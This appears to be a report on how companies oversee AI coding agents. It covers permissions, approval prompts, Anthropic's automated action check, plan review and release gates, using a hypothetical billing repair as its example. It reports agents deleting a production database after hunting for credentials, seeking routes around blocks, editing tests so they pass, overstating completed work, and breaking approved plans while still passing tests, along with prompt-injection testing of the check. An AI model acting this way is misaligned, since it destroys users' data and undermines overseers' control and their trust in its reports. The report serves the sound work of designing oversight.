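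How long an agent's identity should last is unsettled. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft written for the IETF, requires a unique identifier for every agent and relies on it staying the same for as long as the identity exists. NIST's concept paper leaves open whether the details attached to an identity should be fixed or change with each task. If Pellworth gave an agent a new identity for each task, it could let all rights lapse when the task ended. A permanent identity would let it count the agent's mistakes over a year, which it would need to do before handing over a class of actions. Pellworth could do both by keeping one identifier for the agent and issuing new credentials for every task.

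None of this justifies postponing basic precautions. NIST's August post points out that companies can already issue narrow, short-lived tokens that work for only one service.

### Permitted but not intended

Even perfect access control leaves a gap, because its rules specify which actions are allowed on which resources but don't capture the user's purpose. In the untidy folder that Qu and colleagues used as a test, permission to delete files covered both the rubbish and the only copy of the production credentials. A narrower rule could have protected the credentials file, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. At Pellworth, an agent with permission to edit the invoicing code to correct the price lookup can also rewrite every discount, because both changes are edits to the same file.

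Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. They also recommend letting users specify whether a refusal applies to one action or a whole approach. An ordinary access rule can't express that difference. If it blocks one database command, the agent may look for another way to get the same result. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may exploit a weakness or find a forgotten credential.

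One proposal is to derive an agent's permissions from each request. Ibrahim and Li describe Potti's Intent-Based Access Control, a system in which a language model translates the user's prompt into permissions for particular tools. An agent asked to correct a spelling mistake would then have no access to the database for that task. This should reduce unnecessary permissions, but it depends on the model interpreting the prompt correctly and on the prompt expressing what the user wants. Pellworth's ticket contains an explicit instruction to delete the column, so such a system would probably permit the deletion.

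Current products mostly rely on the user or a language model to judge whether each action matches the user's intent. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and compared five commercial agents. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, users of the commercial agents often had to choose between the burden of approving actions by hand and letting a language model decide, with little insight into its decisions or control over them.

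## Approving an agent's actions: people and automated checks

When the access rules permit an action, somebody still has to judge whether the user wanted it. Until recently, the developer nearly always made that judgement. With a *permission prompt*, the agent stops, shows a person one action it proposes, such as a shell command, and goes ahead only if the person agrees. Claude Code used to show one before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

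Perhaps 20 of the 50 tool calls in Pellworth's billing repair change a file or run a command. The developer would answer 20 prompts for this ticket and, at three such tickets a day, about 300 a week. Nearly all would be harmless, such as a request to run the tests again, so she would soon learn that approving is almost always right. Reading carefully also slows the work, because the agent waits while she reads. People who answer many such prompts tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

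Approval prompts are often hard to review carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. A developer can read such a line and still not know which files it will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt had not shown what the command would do.

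### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a developer who reads every request and rejects only the harmful one will still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic compares the 3% of permission prompts that users reject with the 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans that they reject. Users do push back on some things, but a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, whereas she has little reason to reject a request to run the tests. The difference is consistent with approval fatigue, though some of it would appear even if users read every prompt.

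Many users remove approval prompts themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Experienced users were already moving towards auto-approval the previous winter. Even if a company requires a person to approve every command, many commands may therefore run without anyone reviewing them.

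### One dangerous command among the prompts

To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic planted one in each session of a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran. Anthropic compared the answers with the decisions on the same commands by auto mode, its *automated check* (a model or rule that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a person).

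The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, or 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, so they were worst at spotting the commands that the check also missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone.

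Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Pellworth's developer would reach her fiftieth prompt during her third ticket of the day. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop compares different people at different points in a session. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the drop than it seems to. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised the command's position.

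The testers also worked in an artificial setting, with no code or customers of their own at risk, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing they approved would do real harm. A Pellworth developer who knows that a wrong command could wipe out the salons' bookings has much more reason to read each command before approving it. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did better. A check that blocked every action would have scored 100%, and Anthropic did not publish how often its check blocked harmless actions in the same sessions.

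Developers working on their own live systems would therefore probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though nobody has measured how many more. But to match the automated check, they would have to refuse more than six times as many as the testers did. The check seems likely to beat the typical user at stopping plainly dangerous commands. The experiment can't show how it compares with an expert who knows the system and has only one command to consider.

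Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that did harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. These users had something to lose, but they chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so a company can't use them to estimate how often to expect such harm.

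### What developers say they do

The best independent evidence is a survey by Wu and colleagues, which asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven kinds of agent action without close review. 21% said they often let an agent read passwords and other sensitive files this way, and 36% said the same of access to the internet or outside services. 64% often approved at least one of the seven kinds without close review.

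Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new code side by side, less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

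Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more problems and approve more without close review, in ways the adjustment missed. That is more likely than hearing about problems making people careless. Still, these findings don't support the idea that a training session on past incidents would solve the problem.

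The 61% needs careful interpretation because it would count a developer who reads every deletion request but approves web searches without reading them, which may be a sensible way to divide her attention. The figures are also self-reported, and the sample was not random.

Salerno and colleagues found that developers read some permission requests more carefully than others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. In interviews, one practitioner said they had stopped caring because the requests were so similar, and saw no way to go through them all. Another said that having to click every ten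 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

The testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, far fewer than they should have if people really slowed down for deletions and surprises. To some extent, the testers probably cared less than working developers do, and developers probably also overestimate how careful they are, as people often do when describing their own habits. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar drift in records of what people actually did, with reviewers of agents' finished code approving more and commenting less as they gain experience.

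Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools that learn from past answers can create permanent rules that don't reflect the user's preferences, because someone who has clicked "allow" 200 times may have been tired or in a hurry.

### Setting rules in advance

Users can instead decide what to allow before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the task required, including buying travel insurance for $12 and reading private messages.

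One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Participants in the last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
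| Approve each action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules written in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions stopped was about 20 percentage points lower with the rules than with approval of each action (95% interval 8 to 32). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules therefore did not fail because people allowed too much in advance. The rule-writers felt as much in control as the other groups did. Yan recruited some of them later than everyone else, but the result held without those late recruits.

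In the group with the model, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Detecting an unwanted action is of limited use if people often approve it when asked.

These participants stopped a much larger share of actions than Anthropic's testers did, even though some of the actions looked quite helpful. They answered at most 18 prompts, each written in plain language and stating the amount or recipient, whereas developers see hundreds of raw commands. That may explain the gap, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Not every approval was a mistake. When the assistant offered to phone the airport to confirm the flight, 88% of those asked to approve each action agreed, and they may have wanted the help.

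For Pellworth, a rule to "ask before deleting data" would produce a prompt, and the developer's answer would depend on how tired or hurried they were. The rule "never delete data in production" fixes the answer in advance, but a person then has to do every legitimate deletion.

### Approving a plan

A developer can also approve a whole plan before the agent changes anything, making one large decision instead of many small ones. In *plan mode*, the agent reads the code and lists the files it intends to change and how, and the developer accepts the plan or asks for revisions.

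People can approve an agent's plan without reading it carefully, just as they can with approval prompts. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed or rushed through plans, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result later. The researchers therefore built Waypoint, a plan-review tool that lists the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, marks the important decisions, and ends each phase with tests that the work must pass. The reviewer can comment on any part of the plan or reject an assumption.

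Sixteen developers each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager that they had not worked on before, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Review and revision took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. With Waypoint, the developers made 20 requests about tests and evidence, compared with 6 in ordinary plan mode, and 15 about how the software should behave, compared with 7. They also felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unattended. However, they did not do significantly better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. With so few people and questions, the study could easily have missed a modest gain, but Waypoint may have raised the developers' confidence more than their understanding.

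Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision. Some of the developers' requests had become commitments in the plans, which the researchers could check. Agents followed 31 of 33 of these in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the others. The commitments differed in kind as well as number, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two tools. But the seven broken commitments in the other plans show that approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. One agent left out the web and mobile changes in its plan and still passed every test that the researchers had prepared for its ticket.

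The study was small, most of the developers had no more than five years' experience, and the researchers were testing their own design. Its main idea would still be useful for the billing ticket. A permission prompt for the deletion would show a database command that matches the ticket exactly. A plan in this format would have to include the agent's assumption that no other program needs the sign-up column, and its evidence for that. A developer is more likely to remember the January discount when reading that assumption than when reading the command.

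### How an automated check decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a decision by a model. A company's own rules apply before the model decides. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule blocks an action in every mode, and an explicit ask rule still produces a prompt. Anthropic describes the remaining steps as they stood in March.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because developers can see and reverse them with version control, which records every change to the code. Everything else goes to the check, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

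There, a fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer without reasoning, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass. If the filter flags one, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to a person, or the session ends if the agent is running unattended.

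The model that decides receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. It treats whatever the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches", for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Anthropic's list of actions to block also includes searching for other credentials after a login problem, much like what the agent at PocketOS did before it deleted the database.

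Applied to Pellworth, the route would probably work out as follows.

| Action by the agent | Where the decision falls | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoicing code | List of safe actions | Runs |
| Edit the price lookup | Edits inside the project | Runs |
| Run the tests | Fast filter | Runs |
| Push the repair straight into the main code | Slower look | Blocked, because it skips review |
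| Search other folders for a database password | Slower look | Blocked |
| Delete the sign-up column in production | Slower look | Uncertain, because the ticket asks for it |

### Misses and false blocks

A check's *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions it stops. Making a check stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false-block rate. Anthropic's figures from March show how the slower check affects this trade-off.

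| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The fast filter alone would wrongly block about four calls in a task of 50 tool calls. Adding the slower check cuts this to one false block in every five such tasks, which makes long unattended runs practical, but the combined check misses more than twice as many overeager actions as the fast filter alone.

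The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a model to notice too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it took an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers were probably easier to catch, since they had been swapped in and did not have to relate to the task. That may be why the check missed only 11% of them. For a company worried about overeager agents, the 17% figure is more relevant, though it comes from a much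 smaller sample and an earlier version.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks in three coding agents on ambiguous tasks and found higher miss rates than Anthropic had found. Misses and false blocks both fell in all three products when each request stated what the agent was allowed to change, which takes very little effort to add. A Pellworth developer could write, for example, that the agent may edit only the invoicing code and its tests.

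Anthropic also commissioned outside tests of auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of the check's effectiveness, however, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all of these attacks even with permission checks switched off, with an average attack success rate of 0.09%.

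### The change of default

At first, users had to turn on auto mode. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set another default kept it, and customers on the Enterprise plan or a cloud provider still had to opt in. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users.

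Anthropic reports that, at business customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. People who have more work for agents are more likely to turn auto mode on, so the mode itself may account for only part of the difference.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Before August, new users approved every command by hand unless they changed the setting, but now a model decides by default. At Pellworth, agents could start running commands without a person's approval and without management discussing it, unless an administrator had fixed the mode for the whole company. A colleague may still have to approve the pull request, though.

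### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose Pellworth's agents propose 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and either people or an automated check reviews them all. If people stop 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, about 8.6 of the ten get through. If the check stops 89%, about 1.1 get through. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the check also stops about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions.

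The 13.6% and 89% rates describe planted commands in an artificial study, while the 0.4% rate comes from Anthropic staff's everyday work with the March version. The ten dangerous actions are invented, so the example is an illustration of how the rates combine, not a forecast for Pellworth.

Other assumptions change the numbers more than the ranking. With the 17% miss rate for real overeager actions, the check lets through 1.7 of the ten dangerous actions. People would let through four if they stopped 60%, which is roughly the share of unrequested actions that Yan's participants stopped when they approved each action. A person would have to stop more than 83% to do better than the check. Some experts could probably do that for a while, but at ten seconds per prompt, reading all 10,000 would take about 28 hours.

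Of the roughly 49 actions that the check blocks, only nine are dangerous. If a developer had to make the final decision on every block, she would see that four in five were false alarms and might well start approving them out of habit. Claude Code avoids some of this by returning most blocks to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed, so a false block tends to lead to one more attempt without needing anyone's attention.

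The calculation also treats all ten dangerous actions as equally bad. If one of them is deleting the sign-up column, it matters more than the other nine combined, and both gates might let it through. The developer would see a command that matches the ticket, and the check would find an explicit request from the user. Pellworth could use a deny rule to block agents from taking this kind of action, or an ask rule to have a person review it first.

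Anthropic itself does not recommend leaving such decisions to auto mode. In March it wrote that the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it announced the new default in August, it advised users to still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. For the sign-up column, that would mean finding out what else reads it before approving the command.

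## Reviewing and releasing what agents produce

By the time the pull request for Pellworth's billing repair arrives, the agent has already run its commands. Reviewing the code can't undo them, but it can keep a faulty change from reaching the salons. A *release gate* is a check that a change must pass before it reaches production. Most companies have several, and add monitoring and rollback for faults that get past them.

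| Safeguard | What it usually deals with | What it could miss in the billing repair |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A poor approach, or edits nobody asked for | A discount program that the pull request doesn't touch |
| Automated tests | Changes to behaviour that already has a test | A salon that changes plan twice in a month |
| Security scan | Passwords in the code, libraries with known weaknesses | A page that shows one salon another salon's invoices |
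| Staged release | Crashes and errors in ordinary use | A fault that appears only on invoice day |
| Monitoring | Shifts in something the company measures | Wrong invoices that go out on time |
| Rollback | Faults in the program itself | Invoices that salons have already received |

A review is a gate only if it can stop the release. Jarmak contrasts this with an advisory review, where a change can go ahead even after a reviewer rejects it. Scans are often advisory in practice. Liu and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), looked at problems that agents had introduced and that a scanner can find by reading code. They found that 22.7% of these were still in the latest version of the projects.

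Whether a staged release exposes a fault depends on which customers get the new version first, and when. Suppose the repair miscalculates the bill for one salon in 500. If Pellworth releases it to 20 salons, there is about a 4% chance that any of them is affected (1 − 0.998²⁰). If invoices go out on the first of the month, a two-day trial starting on the tenth produces no invoices. Pellworth would learn more by calculating last month's invoices with the old and new code, without sending them, and having a person check the differences.

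### When one agent writes the code and the tests

The ticket doesn't specify what a salon should pay if it changes plan on the 15th. Suppose the contract applies the new price from that day, but the agent assumes the new price starts next month. The agent writes the code that way, then writes a test that expects the old price until the end of the month. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. A reviewer who sees a passing test for this case may be less likely to check the contract.

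Adding an AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the tests miss. If the tests miss 20% of faults and the reviewer independently catches 80% of those, 4% of all faults get past both. If the reviewer misreads the ticket in the same way as the agent that wrote the tests, close to 20% could still get through.

An agent's own report that it has finished is even weaker evidence. Jarmak describes a test of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial but, according to an outside check, had solved the task in only 44% of them.

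Pellworth could have someone who knows the contracts write down the expected invoices before the agent starts. It could also require a person to approve any edit to existing tests, since an agent may change a test to make it pass. Developers can check how well the tests catch errors by planting a fault in the code, a technique called mutation testing. If someone makes the code charge double and every test still passes, the tests aren't checking the price. But mutation testing won't show whether the agent misunderstood the contract.

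### Not enough reviewer hours

Suppose Pellworth's ten developers together open ten pull requests a day, and each spends 45 minutes a day reviewing colleagues' work. The company then has 7.5 hours of review time available each day. The review time it needs is the number of pull requests multiplied by the time each review takes.

The number of changes that agents add varies by company. Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests with command-line agents. At Spotify, monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Changes may also get bigger. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) that the average pull request was 51% larger when teams used AI most than when they used it least.

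| Pellworth's situation | Pull requests a day | Minutes each | Hours needed | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 30 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 24% more changes | 12.4 | 30 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Twice as many | 20 | 30 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Twice as many, and larger | 20 | 45 | 15 | 7.5 |

With a gain like Microsoft's, the reviewers can still keep up. If output doubles to 20 pull requests a day, they can review only 15, so the backlog grows by five a day. After four weeks, 100 are waiting, and a new one waits about seven working days for review. If the changes also get larger, the team can review only ten a day, which is no more than it produced before using agents.

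CircleCI, which sells automated testing, analysed 22 million test and build runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that daily activity had risen 40% on branches since the first quarter, but only 17% on the main code. Teams may be starting more changes than they finish, although the gap would also widen if agents tested each change more often.

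Reviewers can also avoid a queue by reading faster. Handling 20 pull requests in 7.5 hours would leave them 22.5 minutes for each instead of 30. A manager who tracked only waiting times would not notice that reviews had become shorter.

In one study, AI reviewers did little to shorten the wait. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were merged at a rate only about 4% higher, at any given moment, than others. Review also slows work at a company that makes coding agents. According to the publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team any more, but verification, code review and security did.

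### Stripe keeps the reviewers

The payments company Stripe has automated much of the work before review. Stripe's *Minions* describes its in-house coding agents, which an engineer usually starts with a Slack message. By early 2026, Stripe was merging over 1,300 pull requests a week that contained no human-written code, though people still reviewed all of them.

Stripe runs each agent on a separate development machine without access to production, real customer data or the open internet. A mistake can damage only that machine, so the agent works without permission prompts. Ordinary code carries out the fixed steps, such as checking the style and pushing the branch, while the agent handles the steps that need judgement. Stripe has more than three million tests and runs the relevant ones when the agent pushes its work. If some fail, the agent gets one chance to fix the code and push again.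 After the second round, the branch goes back to the engineer who requested it, because Stripe sees diminishing returns from further rounds.

When the engineer is satisfied with the result, she asks a colleague to review it, so two people normally see a change before it merges. If each colleague's review takes half an hour, 1,300 reviews a week would take 650 hours, the full working time of about 16 people. That would help explain why Stripe calls developer attention one of its most constrained resources. The reviews may take much less time than this, because engineers give the agents many small jobs, such as repairing unreliable tests.

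Stripe shows that a company can let agents write code on a large scale without letting them merge it. It doesn't report how many of the agents' changes reviewers reject or how many later cause problems, so readers can't tell from its account how well the review works.

### How much review agents' code gets

Many open-source projects are less strict. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of pull requests from the same projects in 2025: those opened by people without an agent, those opened by people with one, and those opened by agents from their own accounts. The averages below combine the study's results for newcomers and established contributors.

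| Who opened the pull request | Share merged | Average time to merge | Comments per merged change | Merged without outside human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person without an agent | 83% | 3.1 days | 2.8 | 20% |
| A person with an agent | 81% | 10 hours | 0.3 | 79% |
| An agent's own account | 55% | 2.4 days | 3.3 | 2% |

Newcomers to a project who used an agent got the least scrutiny, although newcomers normally get the most. Projects merged the agent users' changes after about four hours on average, compared with 3.7 days for newcomers without an agent.

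Some of the 79% of code counted as unreviewed may still have been read, because Gao and colleagues didn't count feedback from the person who opened the pull request. If a developer carefully read her agent's work and merged it herself, they would have recorded no review. They also suspect that people gave agents the easier jobs. The second group may include changes that an agent wrote entirely, because the researchers sorted pull requests by account and not by how much the person contributed.

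Other studies found more discussion of agents' work. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged all five agents' changes faster than people's, but four of the five agents' changes drew more comments. In Gao's figures, agents with their own accounts also drew slightly more comments than people did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Agents' changes therefore seem to take somewhat more effort to review, but in open-source projects often nobody other than the author reviews them.

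### Defects after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged changes by five agents in popular open-source projects during the first half of 2025 and searched for later pull requests that repaired them within 30 days. To count as a repair, a pull request had to edit one of the same files, and a model had to classify it as fixing a fault in the original change. The researchers had checked the model against human judgements.

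In the period that allowed a direct comparison, 3.68% of agents' merges needed such a fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same project, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The same agent supplied 69.6% of the fixes to agents' code, and people supplied 27.4%. About half of the fixes came within the first week, so a staged release lasting a day or two would end before most of the fixes were made.

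The rates are low, but the number of fixes can still become significant as output grows. If Pellworth goes from 200 merges a month to 400 and its rate rises from 2.34% to 3.68%, follow-up fixes rise from about five a month to about 15. The agents in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The method also counts only faults that someone noticed and repaired.

Data on companies come mostly from surveys and vendors. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, measures stability in two ways, as the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) explains. The *change failure rate* is the share of deployments that fail, and the *rework rate* is the share that were unplanned and made because of a problem in production. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded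 that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, report that greater use of AI went together with faster but less stable delivery.

In its report on returns from AI, DORA (2026) expects productivity and stability to dip temporarily in most organisations while they adapt. It counts instability as a cost of adoption because, as InfoQ (2026) explains, more code can overwhelm deployment pipelines and manual review.

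Faros reports much worse results from the records of 22,000 developers up to March 2026. When teams used AI most, they had 58% more monthly incidents and 29% more bugs per pull request than when they used it least. They also merged 31% more pull requests without any review, and the median time in review was more than five times as long.

Faros's most dramatic figure, a more than threefold rise in incidents per pull request, doesn't fit its others. Developers merged 16% more pull requests each, so monthly incidents should have roughly quadrupled unless teams shrank a lot. Faros needs data from only six companies to report a figure, so the two figures may come from different companies. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed over the two years.

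Faros and DORA disagree about whether good engineering practice offers protection. DORA's idea of AI as an amplifier implies that it does, while Faros found the same deterioration in well-run organisations. Neither answers the question for agents, because DORA asked about AI in general and agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's data. By August, CircleCI's customers were passing tests on their main code more often, after a five-year low, which suggests that teams have since adapted. This is encouraging for broken builds, but it doesn't show whether fewer faults reached their own customers.

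### A health platform that agents wrote and reviewed

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build a working platform for a healthcare practice. It handles scheduling and payroll and helps staff take notes. She could not have written the code herself or realistically checked it line by line. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

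At the start of each session, the main agent read a rulebook and lists of current tasks, because it kept no memory of earlier sessions. The operator described a feature and approved or revised the agent's approach. The agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a second agent that had not seen the first one's conversation reviewed the result. The operator then tried the feature in a private test version. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question and compare their independent answers. She also sent new agents to audit wider parts of the system for problems the routine reviews had missed.

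Nothing reached production without her approval. Agents could propose lessons for the rulebook, but she decided which ones to add, because a bad rule could have affected every later session. The agents never had access to production data.

The arrangement worked best for things she could see. She could try a booking page and judge whether it behaved properly, but to tell whether a backup was usable, she relied on checks that agents had built, and several of those checks were misleading.

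Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it left out any check that did not run. If 100 checks were due, 20 never ran and 76 of the other 80 passed, the report would show a pass rate of 95% instead of 76%.

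In the most serious incident, a monitor with the power to act misclassified a legitimate long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. At Pellworth, a similar monitor might misclassify the three-hour monthly invoice run as a failure, keep restarting it, and bill some salons twice.

The operator responded by testing the checks. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had failures recreated to see whether the right check would detect them. When she confirmed a fault, she asked an agent to fix it, look for similar ones and record the lesson. Ferris and Bonilla recommend asking whether a check tests the outcome or only something easier to measure, whether it ran, and whether missing results remain visible. They also recommend limiting what a check can do, so that one wrong result can't immediately cause harm.

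The researchers compared the project's checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when building them. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items (82%). This is a good result for someone without training, but the models may have already learned these public standards. Covering an item also doesn't prove that the check works. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems.

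The study covers one project, and the operator helped design the process she describes. It doesn't compare that process with ordinary development or assess whether the platform was secure or met health-privacy law. It shows that someone can keep control over releases without reading the code. But that person has to know what each check actually tested, which may be difficult if they can't read the code behind it.

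### Releasing on automated checks alone

There is a reasonable case for removing the human reviewer from many changes. Tests check the five-hundredth change of the week as thoroughly as the first, and a company can buy more computers more easily than it can find experienced reviewers. In *How agentic coding strains enterprise software delivery*, Gayton (2026) reports the view of Moritz Plassnig, chief executive of CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools, that having people review every line "just doesn't scale". Baolin and Harvey also suggest that spending on better test automation may bring more benefit than improving manual review.

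Human review is also a weaker alternative than it appears. A reviewer with 22 minutes for a large change may do little more than confirm that the tests passed. If so, removing the approval step would save a lot of waiting with little effect on safety.

However, passing the checks only shows that a change met the conditions someone thought to write down. The healthcare project's backup monitors had this weakness, and among respondents to VentureBeat's August survey who test before deployment, 61% had seen a failure after the tests passed. Even automated testing has limited capacity. Plassnig expects companies to run only the tests that matter for each change, which saves time but relies on software to choose the right ones.

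So automated release is most defensible when established tests cover the behaviour, a fault would show up quickly, and the company could reverse its effects. Pellworth's library updates mostly meet these conditions. A change to when a new price takes effect doesn't, because an invoice with the wrong price can look normal. According to InfoQ, Spotify responded to its growing volume of changes partly by working on testing, observability (the ability to see what a running system is doing) and rollback capacity. That work makes sense whether or not a person approves each change, since some faults will get through regardless.

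### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores the program, but not everything the program did while it was running.

| What changed at Pellworth | Does rollback undo it? | What else the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| A new button on the booking page | Yes | Nothing |
| A library version | Usually | Repair any data the new version stored in a different format |
| Card payments for wrong amounts | No | Refund the salons |
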